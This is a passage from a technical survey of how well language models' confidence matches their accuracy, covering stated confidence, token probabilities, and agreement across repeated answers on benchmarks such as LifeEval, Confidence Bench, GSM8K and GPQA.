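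The models were overconfident at the one-year range and underconfident at the 20-year range. At one year, their mean confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was only 9.6%. At 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two ranges, a little more than half of the 82-point rise in the true probability.

Reasoning models, which train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than ordinary chat models:

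| Model group | Mean true probability | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| 6 chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |

The best possible guesses would average 56.8%, so both groups guessed ages almost equally well and differed mainly in their confidence. The hard-easy coefficient measures how much overconfidence rises per unit of difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best achievable probability. When a question becomes ten percentage points harder, overconfidence rises by about 2 percentage points in the reasoning models and 7 in the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, about what a model would get if its confidence did not change with difficulty.

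Some of the reasoning models may have relied on memorized life tables, which are public. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7's good calibration doesn't seem to depend on memorized tables. The check found no sign of them in 692 of the model's 751 answers, and on those its ECE was 0.037 and its coefficient 0.177, almost the same as on the full set. The split between reasoning and chat models is also rough. The study counts Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but that model's coefficient of 0.192 is close to the average for reasoning models.

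### Difficulty a model can and cannot see

LifeEval states its difficulty openly, since anyone can see that a one-year range is harder to hit than a 20-year range. Many hard questions look easy. *Confidence Bench*, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has both sorts among its four types of multiple-choice question, with 50 of each:

- Spatial reasoning: where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and flips the mug onto a table.
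- High-precision mathematics: the third decimal digit of √867, multiplied by √456 and rounded.
- Word lookup: the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*.
- Unknowable: the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

The wording of the kiosk question alone suggests that a model can only guess. The Harry Potter question looks like ordinary recall, and a model that doesn't remember the passage can still produce a plausible word. If calibration depends on whether a question's wording shows how hard it is, overconfidence should be worse on word-lookup questions like the Harry Potter one.

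The results only partly fit that idea. On unknowable questions the models usually stated 25%, the chance level, helped by a prompt that said 25 means guessing randomly among the four options. High-performing models were right more often than that, which made them underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model, was slightly underconfident on unknowable questions and severely overconfident on word lookup, but it was also severely overconfident on spatial questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types, including word lookup, so hidden difficulty doesn't mislead every model. The word-lookup scores are also harder to interpret because OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often declined to reproduce text for copyright reasons, and the benchmark counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

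The overall scores of selected models show how loosely calibration follows accuracy. The human tester had internet access and one minute per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
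| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but by Brier score this rests on a near-tie between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Both scores round to 0.103, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more convincing, because they had almost the same accuracy on the same questions but Gemini's ECE was twice as high. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121).

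A more direct test is to make a problem harder without making it look harder. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. In separate chats, the models rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could be due to chance, so there was no sign that they noticed the added difficulty.

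Their ratings of the clean problems did not predict accuracy much better. Accuracy was 67% on the quarter of cases they rated easiest, 68% on the next, 59% on the third and 38% on the hardest. The models could pick out the very hard problems but hardly distinguished among the rest. However, a difficulty rating isn't a confidence score, and a model that has worked through a problem may judge it differently from one that has only read it.

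A model's answers may vary more on harder problems even when its own ratings don't reflect the difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that got them wrong. It then reworded each problem in seven ways and checked whether the tested model kept giving the same answer. Inconsistency had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.53 to 0.56 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.24 to 0.26 for the average uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. Even among problems the tested model got right, its answers varied more on those that more of the other models got wrong. The link also held on MMLU, logical deduction and reading comprehension.

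### Whether families differ only in difficulty

Difficulty does not fully explain overconfidence. If it did, two kinds of question with the same accuracy would produce the same overconfidence. But Michael and colleagues found that all eleven models were more accurate on SAT reading than on BoolQ trivia, yet stated lower confidence on the reading questions. Insensitivity to difficulty could explain similar confidence on both sets, but not lower confidence on the set that models answered more accurately.

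The way models were asked for their confidence could explain some of that reversal. They give one number on BoolQ but a probability for each of four options on SAT-EN, which may lead them to spread their confidence. SciQ is a fairer comparison because it uses the same four-option format as SAT-EN. Four models (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) were at least as accurate on SAT-EN as on SciQ, yet their confidence averaged 87% on the reading questions and 93% on the science questions. Something other than error rate therefore lowers their stated confidence on reading questions. Asking which choice "best describes" a passage may suggest more ambiguity than a question about cell biology does, but the study didn't test this.

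Juslin and colleagues compared people's overconfidence on questions that researchers had selected with their overconfidence on questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. On sets matched for difficulty, with 65% of answers correct, overconfidence was 0.10 for the selected questions and 0.05 for the random ones. They attribute the difference to question writers favoring surprising facts, for which a normally reliable cue gives the wrong answer. AI benchmarks may have the same problem, particularly when their makers keep only questions that current models fail.

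Difficulty explains a lot of the variation between families, then, but probably not all of it, and accuracy also fails to explain how MMLU's subject areas rank in calibration. To separate the two influences, researchers could test several families at several levels of difficulty and fit a model such as

$$\text{overconfidence}=\alpha_{\text{family}}+\beta\times\text{difficulty}$$

If $\alpha$ were the same for every family, difficulty alone would account for the differences. If $\alpha$ differed between arithmetic and law at equal difficulty, the kind of question would matter too. The slope $\beta$ might also differ between families, as it does between models on LifeEval.

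The measure of difficulty should not come from the answers used to calculate overconfidence. Otherwise, when a model does badly on a set by chance, the set will look hard and the model will look overconfident on it, so bad luck will appear to be an effect of difficulty. Bao and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the tested model when they count how many models fail a problem. The measured difficulty still depends on which other models answer. When they split their eight reference models into two groups, the groups' difficulty rankings had a correlation of 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.52 on the other.

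Researchers also have to allow for guessing. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1:

$$\text{normalized accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

On this scale, 75% accuracy on yes-or-no questions equals 62.5% on four-option questions, since both are halfway from chance to perfect. The paper used the measure to test whether stated confidence and token probability agree more closely on easier tasks. Across eight tasks the estimated slope was 0.36, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.84 to 1.56, so the effect could be strong in either direction. Xiong's team also had only eight datasets for its comparison of five families, too few to separate the effects of subject and difficulty.

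Simulated cases could give researchers much tighter control over task difficulty. In *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a short memo and estimates the probability that a conference will accept a paper or that a company will default on its debts. *ProbabilityBench* generates the outcomes from explicit rules, so researchers know the exact probability for every memo. They can make a case more uncertain by hiding facts from the memo, or by adding randomness to the outcome without changing the memo. Setting paper acceptance and company default to the same level of unavoidable error would show whether models are still more overconfident about one than the other. The published comparison of 16 models used only one level of hidden information and didn't match the two subjects in this way.

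## Token probabilities on recall, arithmetic and expert questions

The confidence that 2023 models stated barely changed with question difficulty. Token probabilities might follow difficulty more closely, because a model computes them for each question and doesn't have to state its certainty as a number. How well token probabilities match accuracy depends on the model's training and on whether the answer is a single letter or longer text.

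### From letter probabilities to a confidence score

Suppose a four-option question ends with the words "Correct Answer:". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_{u}e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the sum covers all possible tokens, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Say the letters A to D get probabilities of 0.04, 0.56, 0.12 and 0.08. The model's answer is B. The remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that aren't option letters, such as a "The" that would open a sentence. A researcher can use 0.56 as the confidence in B, or divide it by the total for the four letters, which gives 0.56/0.80 = 0.70:

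$$\text{normalized confidence}=\frac{P(\text{chosen letter})}{P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)}$$

Normalized confidence in the most probable of four letters is never below 0.25.

The choice between the two scores can change the result a lot. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) calculated ECE with and without normalization for five small models on five benchmarks, with five prompts each. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 after a correction for an inconsistency in their scoring. The difference was largest for a Mistral model judging short movie-review sentences, which had an ECE of 0.891 without normalization and 0.066 with it.

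Normalization matters most for base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured the total probability assigned to the four answer letters. With their main prompt, it averaged 24% for base models and 99% for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Without normalization, base models would look very unsure of their answers, although the low probabilities mostly reflect a failure to respond with a letter.

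### Base models and the effect of tuning

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, the BIG-bench tasks and even LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved questions. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-bench tasks, so these models were not worse calibrated on harder tasks, whereas stated confidence usually is.

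The good calibration depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues extended the method to open questions with a score they called P(True). The model reads a question and a proposed answer, then chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the probability it gives (A) is its confidence. The largest model was well calibrated on answers taken from multiple-choice tests, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. It had more trouble judging its own answers, and without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, but less on GSM8K and programming tasks,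 which need long answers, than on trivia and simple arithmetic.

Base models have a reason to be well calibrated. In training, a model pays a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If B follows a certain kind of question 70% of the time, the expected penalty for giving B a probability of $p$ is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.7$. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, uses the same penalty. Training on human preferences generally doesn't, and the model can earn more reward by concentrating its probability on the replies people prefer.

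*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points to preference training as the cause of miscalibration. It compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The last version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The test grouped answers by meaning instead of using the probabilities of answer letters, and it covered only one family of models.

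Kadavath and colleagues found poor calibration in models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and largely corrected it on three evaluations by raising the temperature to 2.5. If two options have logits that differ by 5, the favored one gets a probability of 0.993 at a temperature of 1, but 0.881 at 2.5. The favored option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later reported that GPT-4's ECE also rose after tuning.

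Tuned models can differ widely in calibration. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time when it gave them a probability of about 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers were right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Later models are still miscalibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.252 on medical exam questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on both example replies and preferences. A correction based on a base model's confidence cut this to 0.054. The same method lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070, using confidence from Google's much smaller Gemma 3 12B.

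### From recall to expert questions

In their first experiment, Müller and colleagues extended OpenAI's analysis to open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 and to four kinds of multiple-choice question. MMLU mostly tests factual recall, ARC-Challenge has multi-step school science questions, and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K covers arithmetic. GPQA has graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, written so that looking up a fact is not enough. Base and instruction-tuned models had to reply with one letter. Reasoning models could work through the problem before the researchers read the probability of the final letter.

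ECE was substantially higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised it in most model families, because many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter regardless of the question, which Müller and colleagues call polarization. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were the main exception. Base models gave the answer letters more than twice as much total probability with a plainer prompt, so the prompt used in the comparison did not favor them.

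Polarized confidence is nearly the same on every question, as stated confidence was in 2023 models, so ECE may rise from recall to expert questions largely because accuracy falls. The one-letter format also lowers accuracy on GSM8K, because models without a reasoning stage can't write out their arithmetic.

Müller and colleagues argue that raising the temperature can't repair polarized scores, although it worked for the models of 2022. If two logits differ by 20 instead of 5, the favored option still gets a probability of 0.9997 at a temperature of 2.5. A much higher temperature would lower that probability, but they expect differences between such extreme scores to be mostly noise, though they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues had warned that more intensive training could do damage that temperature would not fix.

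Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral produced reasoning that narrowed to one option early, and their letter probabilities were as polarized as those of instruction-tuned models. The DeepSeek-R1 models and Alibaba's Qwen3 produced reasoning that covered several options at length. Their letter probabilities stayed spread out, and they were calibrated about as well as base models or better.

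Müller and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how each company trains its models, which would explain why it follows the provider more than model size or architecture. With only six reasoning models from four providers, this is still a guess. Mistral is a partial exception, because its instruction-tuned models were mostly not polarized but its reasoning model, Magistral, was. Magistral's result also needs some caution because the model often failed to stop reasoning, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to answer with a letter.

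### Answers longer than one letter

An arithmetic answer may come at the end of a paragraph of working. If the reply has $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and $K$ is the set of tokens that make up the final result, the three usual scores are

$$C_{\text{whole}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad C_{\text{length}}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Bigr)^{1/n},\qquad C_{\text{key}}=\prod_{i\in K}p_i$$

The whole-sequence score falls so sharply with length that a long reply usually gets almost zero. Xiong and colleagues compared all three scores with stated confidence for GPT-3. When the model reasoned before answering, whole-sequence ECE almost equaled accuracy on four of five datasets. On GSM8K, ECE was 0.5230 and accuracy was 0.5231, as expected if confidence was near zero on every question.

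A near-zero score can also have low calibration error simply because the model is usually wrong. With the top-K prompt, which asks for several guesses, GPT-3 got only 11.5% of GSM8K right, and whole-sequence probability had the lowest ECE of the four methods, 0.077. Length normalization keeps long answers from scoring near zero, but the score then averages over every word of the explanation. When the model reasoned before answering StrategyQA questions, length-normalized probability had an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.521, barely above chance.

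The table compares the key-token score with stated confidence under the top-K prompt. The last column gives the key-token AUROC when GPT-3 reasoned before answering.

| Dataset | Accuracy, top-K | ECE, key token | ECE, stated | AUROC, key token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, key token after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.5% | 0.356 | 0.774 | 0.693 | 0.541 | 0.584 |
| Date Understanding | 15.7% | 0.742 | 0.835 | 0.543 | 0.508 | 0.403 |
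| StrategyQA | 59.9% | 0.324 | 0.390 | 0.606 | 0.503 | 0.530 |
| Professional Law | 44.9% | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.612 | 0.495 | 0.578 |
| Business Ethics | 61.0% | 0.277 | 0.182 | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.674 |

Under the top-K prompt, key-token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did on all five datasets, though the difference on Business Ethics was tiny. The average AUROC was 0.625 for key-token probability and 0.542 for stated confidence. However, stated confidence was better calibrated on law and ethics, where it had a lower ECE.

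GSM8K had the best key-token AUROC, possibly because GPT-3 spread its probability over many possible numbers when it had to guess one. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a mean key-token confidence of about 47% on GSM8K and 88% to 92% on the other four datasets, assuming the model was overconfident in every bin. When GPT-3 reasoned before answering, its accuracy on GSM8K rose to 52.3%, but its mean key-token confidence rose to about 97% and AUROC fell to 0.584. The answer has usually been worked out by the time the model states it, so the final token's probability may reflect little more than how easy the number is to copy, and a wrong answer copied correctly also gets a high probability.

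### Token probability and stated confidence on the same answers

Small open models much newer than GPT-3 show a similar gap in calibration on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured both kinds of confidence on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
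| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Token probability was better calibrated than stated confidence for every model. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points and token confidence on the same questions by 25 to 60 points. Llama's letter probabilities were quite well calibrated even though it got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, so low accuracy doesn't always mean high ECE. On four easier benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, the difference between the two ECEs was typically near zero or in favor of stated confidence.

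For answers in words, the comparison can depend on the prompt used to calculate the token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected short answers and stated confidence from five open models on four question sets, including trivia and MMLU subjects with the answer options removed. They kept each answer fixed and calculated its length-normalized probability after different prompts. One prompt contained only the question and "Answer:". Another was the original prompt, which asked for a short guess and a probability.

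Mean token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Average ECE hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because token confidence went from mostly too low to too high. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.702, therefore found errors better than token confidence did after the bare question, but usually worse than token confidence did after the original prompt. The AUROC of 0.757 also shows that these models' token probabilities still contained some useful information after instruction tuning.

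Within each model and dataset pair, changing the prompt shifted the ECE gap between token and stated confidence by 0.287 on average, compared with an average gap of 0.304 with the bare question. For AUROC, the shift was 0.189 and the gap 0.145. The effect persisted in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most of it came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and the request for a probability hardly affected the ranking of answers. A chat model given only a question may assign most of its probability to full-sentence replies, which would make a bare name or number improbable even when it is right.

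The effect was much smaller when Kim and Kang listed the options and the models answered with a letter. In this format, the ECE gap changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on science questions. Law and ethics benchmarks use letters and arithmetic benchmarks usually don't, so comparing token probabilities across them may partly measure the difference in answer format.

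## Agreement among repeated answers, and why arithmetic gains most

Token probability comes from a single reply, and a reply that goes wrong early can still end in tokens with probabilities close to 1. Answer agreement compares several replies to the same question. In 2023 it made GPT-3.5's mistakes on grade-school math easy to spot, but it hardly helped on yes-or-no questions. Much of this difference arises because math questions allow many more wrong answers than yes-or-no questions do.

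### Counting matches and weighting them

Agreement is the share of replies to one question that match the chosen answer, but papers differ on whether the chosen answer counts as one of those replies. With five replies, an answer that no other reply matches scores 0.2 if it is counted and 0 if it isn't.

Agreement ignores how sure the model said it was. Xiong and colleagues tested a variant called Avg-Conf, which weights each reply $\hat{y}_i$ by its stated confidence $C_i$:

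$$C_{\text{Avg-Conf}}=\frac{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=\tilde{y}]\,C_i}{\sum_{i}C_i}$$

The bracket equals 1 when a reply matches the chosen answer $\tilde{y}$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose three replies give 18, with stated confidences of 90%, 90% and 80%, and two give 20, with 80% and 60%. Agreement on 18 is 0.6, and Avg-Conf is 260/400, or 0.65. The two scores would be equal if all five replies had stated the same confidence. When every stated confidence lies between 80% and 100%, Avg-Conf for three matching replies out of five stays between about 0.55 and 0.65, so it usually differs only slightly from agreement.

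Pair-Rank works with the top-K prompt, in which each reply lists several guesses from most to least likely. It ignores the stated numbers and uses only the order. Each distinct answer gets a probability $P$, and Pair-Rank assumes that answer $u$ comes ahead of answer $v$ with probability

$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}$$

It then picks the probabilities that add up to 1 and make the observed rankings most likely. If 18 and 20 are the only answers and 18 ranks first in four lists out of five, $P(18)$ is 0.8.

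### Five answers instead of one

Xiong and colleagues compared the confidence stated in a single GPT-3.5 reply with the agreement among five replies to the same question. In both cases, they prompted the model to reason step by step.

| Dataset | Answer | AUROC, one → five | ECE, one → five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number | 0.548 → 0.927 | 0.101 → 0.063 |
| Business Ethics | Four options | 0.560 → 0.790 | 0.300 → 0.207 |
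| Professional Law | Four options | 0.522 → 0.656 | 0.397 → 0.260 |
| Date Understanding | Date | 0.574 → 0.668 | 0.234 → 0.170 |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 0.598 → 0.608 | 0.220 → 0.233 |
| Mean | | 0.564 → 0.730 | 0.250 → 0.187 |

On GSM8K, AUROC rose from barely above chance to a level at which low agreement identifies most errors. On law it improved by about a third as much, and on StrategyQA it hardly changed while ECE got slightly worse. The comparison changes both the number of replies and the source of confidence, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from asking again rather than from the weakness of stated confidence.

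Results also depend on how the varied answers are obtained. Adding misleading hints such as "I think the answer should be" gave an AUROC of 0.886 on GSM8K, not far below plain repetition, and a lower ECE on law (0.183). Rewording the question did much worse on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.744 and an ECE of 0.352. The paper gives no reason for this, but a paraphrase of a word problem can easily lose a detail needed for the calculation.

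Weighting answers by stated confidence (Avg-Conf) helped GPT-3.5 most on the benchmarks where agreement alone had helped least. It raised AUROC from 0.608 to 0.662 on StrategyQA but left it at 0.925 on GSM8K. Mean ECE fell from 0.187 to 0.148.

For GPT-4, the team tested agreement and both variants with the top-K prompt and five replies.

| Dataset | ECE, agreement | ECE, Avg-Conf | ECE, Pair-Rank | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, Avg-Conf | AUROC, Pair-Rank |
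|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.048 | 0.100 | 0.074 | 0.844 | 0.410 | 0.803 |
| Date Understanding | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| Professional Law | 0.211 | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| StrategyQA | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.654 | 0.705 | 0.621 |
| Sports Understanding | 0.134 | 0.106 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| Business Ethics | 0.132 | 0.202 | 0.038 | 0.563 | 0.844 | 0.676 |
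| Mean | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

The mean ECE for Avg-Conf here is the average of the six values above it. The paper prints 0.148, which is the GPT-3.5 mean and looks like a copying error.

Plain agreement again worked best on GSM8K by both measures. Pair-Rank was the best calibrated on average and got ECE below 0.04 on three datasets, but its AUROC on those three was only 0.62 to 0.68. Avg-Conf improved AUROC on every dataset except GSM8K, where AUROC fell to 0.410, worse than chance. Xiong and colleagues don't explain this drop. It is surprising because GPT-3.5's AUROC on the same benchmark barely changed with the same weighting, so the experiment should be rerun before anyone relies on the result.

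### Why wrong numbers rarely match

A simple model of guessing accounts for much of the gap between arithmetic and yes-or-no questions. Suppose each reply to a question is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that errors spread evenly over $m$ possible wrong answers. Another reply then matches a right answer with probability $p$. To match a particular wrong answer, the other reply has to be wrong, which has probability $1-p$, and also has to land on the same one of the $m$ wrong answers:

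$$\Pr(\text{match}\mid\text{right})=p,\qquad \Pr(\text{match}\mid\text{wrong})=\frac{1-p}{m}$$

With $p=0.4$, the number of wrong answers makes an enormous difference:

| Answer format | Wrong answers, $m$ | Another reply matches a right answer | Another reply matches a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Four options | 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ten options | 9 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
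| Number, 20 plausible errors | 20 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Wrong answers get more agreement than right ones on the yes-or-no question, but two wrong replies almost never match on the arithmetic question. The chance that four further replies all repeat a given wrong answer is 0.6⁴, or 13%, on the yes-or-no question and less than one in a million on the arithmetic question, where the wrong replies are spread over 20 numbers.

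Right answers get more agreement than wrong ones whenever the model's accuracy $p$ exceeds $1/(m+1)$, the accuracy of random guessing. This threshold is 50% for a yes-or-no question and about 5% for a numerical question with 20 possible wrong answers.

Agreement can still help somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones on yes-or-no questions, because AUROC compares answers to different questions and some are easier than others. If the chance $p$ that a reply is right is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the rest, another reply matches a right answer 75% of the time and a wrong one 53% of the time. If wrong replies are instead spread evenly over 20 numbers, the second figure drops to 3%.

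This explanation fits the two ends of the GPT-3.5 results, GSM8K and StrategyQA, but not everything in between. Law and Business Ethics questions both have four options, yet AUROC rose much more on Business Ethics, though that set has only 100 questions. Date questions have many possible wrong answers and still gained little. Perhaps their errors cluster, since counting one day too many gives the same wrong date each time.

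### When the same mistake recurs

The assumption of evenly spread errors is the weak point. A misleading phrase in the question, or a false belief picked up in training, can send every reply to the same wrong answer. To allow for this, let $e_a$ be the share of errors that fall on wrong answer $a$. The chance of a match becomes

$$\Pr(\text{match}\mid\text{wrong})=(1-p)\sum_a e_a^2$$

The sum is the probability that two wrong replies coincide. It is $1/m$ when errors spread evenly and 1 when they are all identical.

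Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this probability directly. The study used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long reasoning stage using the same weights, and collected eight replies to each problem. If five replies are wrong and three of those are identical, the estimate for that problem is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

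| Benchmark | Answer | If errors spread evenly | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Whole number below 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| MATH-500 | Number or expression | Near 0 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.111 | 0.590 | 0.771 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 0.333 | 0.609 | 0.744 |

On every benchmark, errors were far more concentrated than the even-spread model assumes. The ordering still holds, because wrong answers coincided less often on open mathematics than on multiple choice. As a rough illustration, using the GPQA figure with reasoning in the formula with $p=0.4$, another reply would match a wrong answer 45% of the time and a right one 40% of the time, so agreement would favor the error. With the AIME figure, another reply would match a wrong answer 12% of the time.

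Reasoning raised the chance of identical errors in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks, two model sizes). One possible explanation is that a reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, and its remaining mistakes are on harder problems. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Nine comparisons had enough of these problems, and reasoning still concentrated the errors in all nine.

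*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's default reply is wrong and 15 sampled replies all mean the same as it. Agreement is then 1, the maximum, so the mistake passes any agreement threshold. According to Althoubi's summary of that work, a detector based on how much the replies vary in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 on other errors but 0.46 on these, and larger models didn't make fewer of them.

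Multiple-choice questions add another problem, because a model can keep choosing the same letter whatever answer it labels. Althoubi cites tests by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%. In the same work, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where agreement among its answers exceeded 0.8. Students on a graduate course collected those data without recording the exact model versions, so the 48% is approximate.

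### Why training on text might calibrate agreement

Finding errors requires only that right answers get more agreement than wrong ones. Calibration requires the level of agreement to match accuracy, so that answers given in 70% of replies are right 70% of the time. Counting replies doesn't guarantee this, but Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple offer a theory of why base models should achieve it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

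They first group replies by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count as Paris. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer is right.

Now suppose that on some set of questions the largest group has 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. The part of a base model's average training penalty that depends on the group's share $q$ is

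$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$$

which is 0.696 at $q=0.7$ and 0.673 at $q=0.6$. The model could therefore lower its penalty by making every phrasing in the largest group slightly less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty.

The theory then assumes that training has already made every improvement that is easy to learn. This adjustment is easy only if the model can make it one token at a time, starting with the first. To make Paris-type answers less likely, the model has to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give one. That prediction requires information about the model's own tendencies, but not about which answer is right. The paper supports these last two steps with proofs of weaker statements, so the theory as a whole remains a conjecture.

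It predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. Preference tuning can break this, because it rewards preferred replies and no longer applies the same penalty. Chain of thought can break it too, because a model can't predict which answer it will reach on a multi-step problem until it has worked through the steps.

The team tested this in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, a harder mathematics set called OpenMathInstruct-2 and two sets of factual questions, all with open answers. Each model gave 50 replies per question as a short answer or a full sentence, and on the mathematics sets also with chain of thought. Results for Qwen3-8B on the harder mathematics set illustrate the pattern, using a smoothed version of ECE:

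| Reply style | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Chain of thought | 0.203 | 0.126 |

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. A small model can get most of these problems wrong and still be calibrated if its wrong answers vary enough. Many tuned models were overconfident. The tuned Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.947, which means it gave almost the same short answer every time it was asked the same question and was almost always wrong. The comparison of three Mistral versions is consistent with this pattern, since only preference tuning made calibration much worse.

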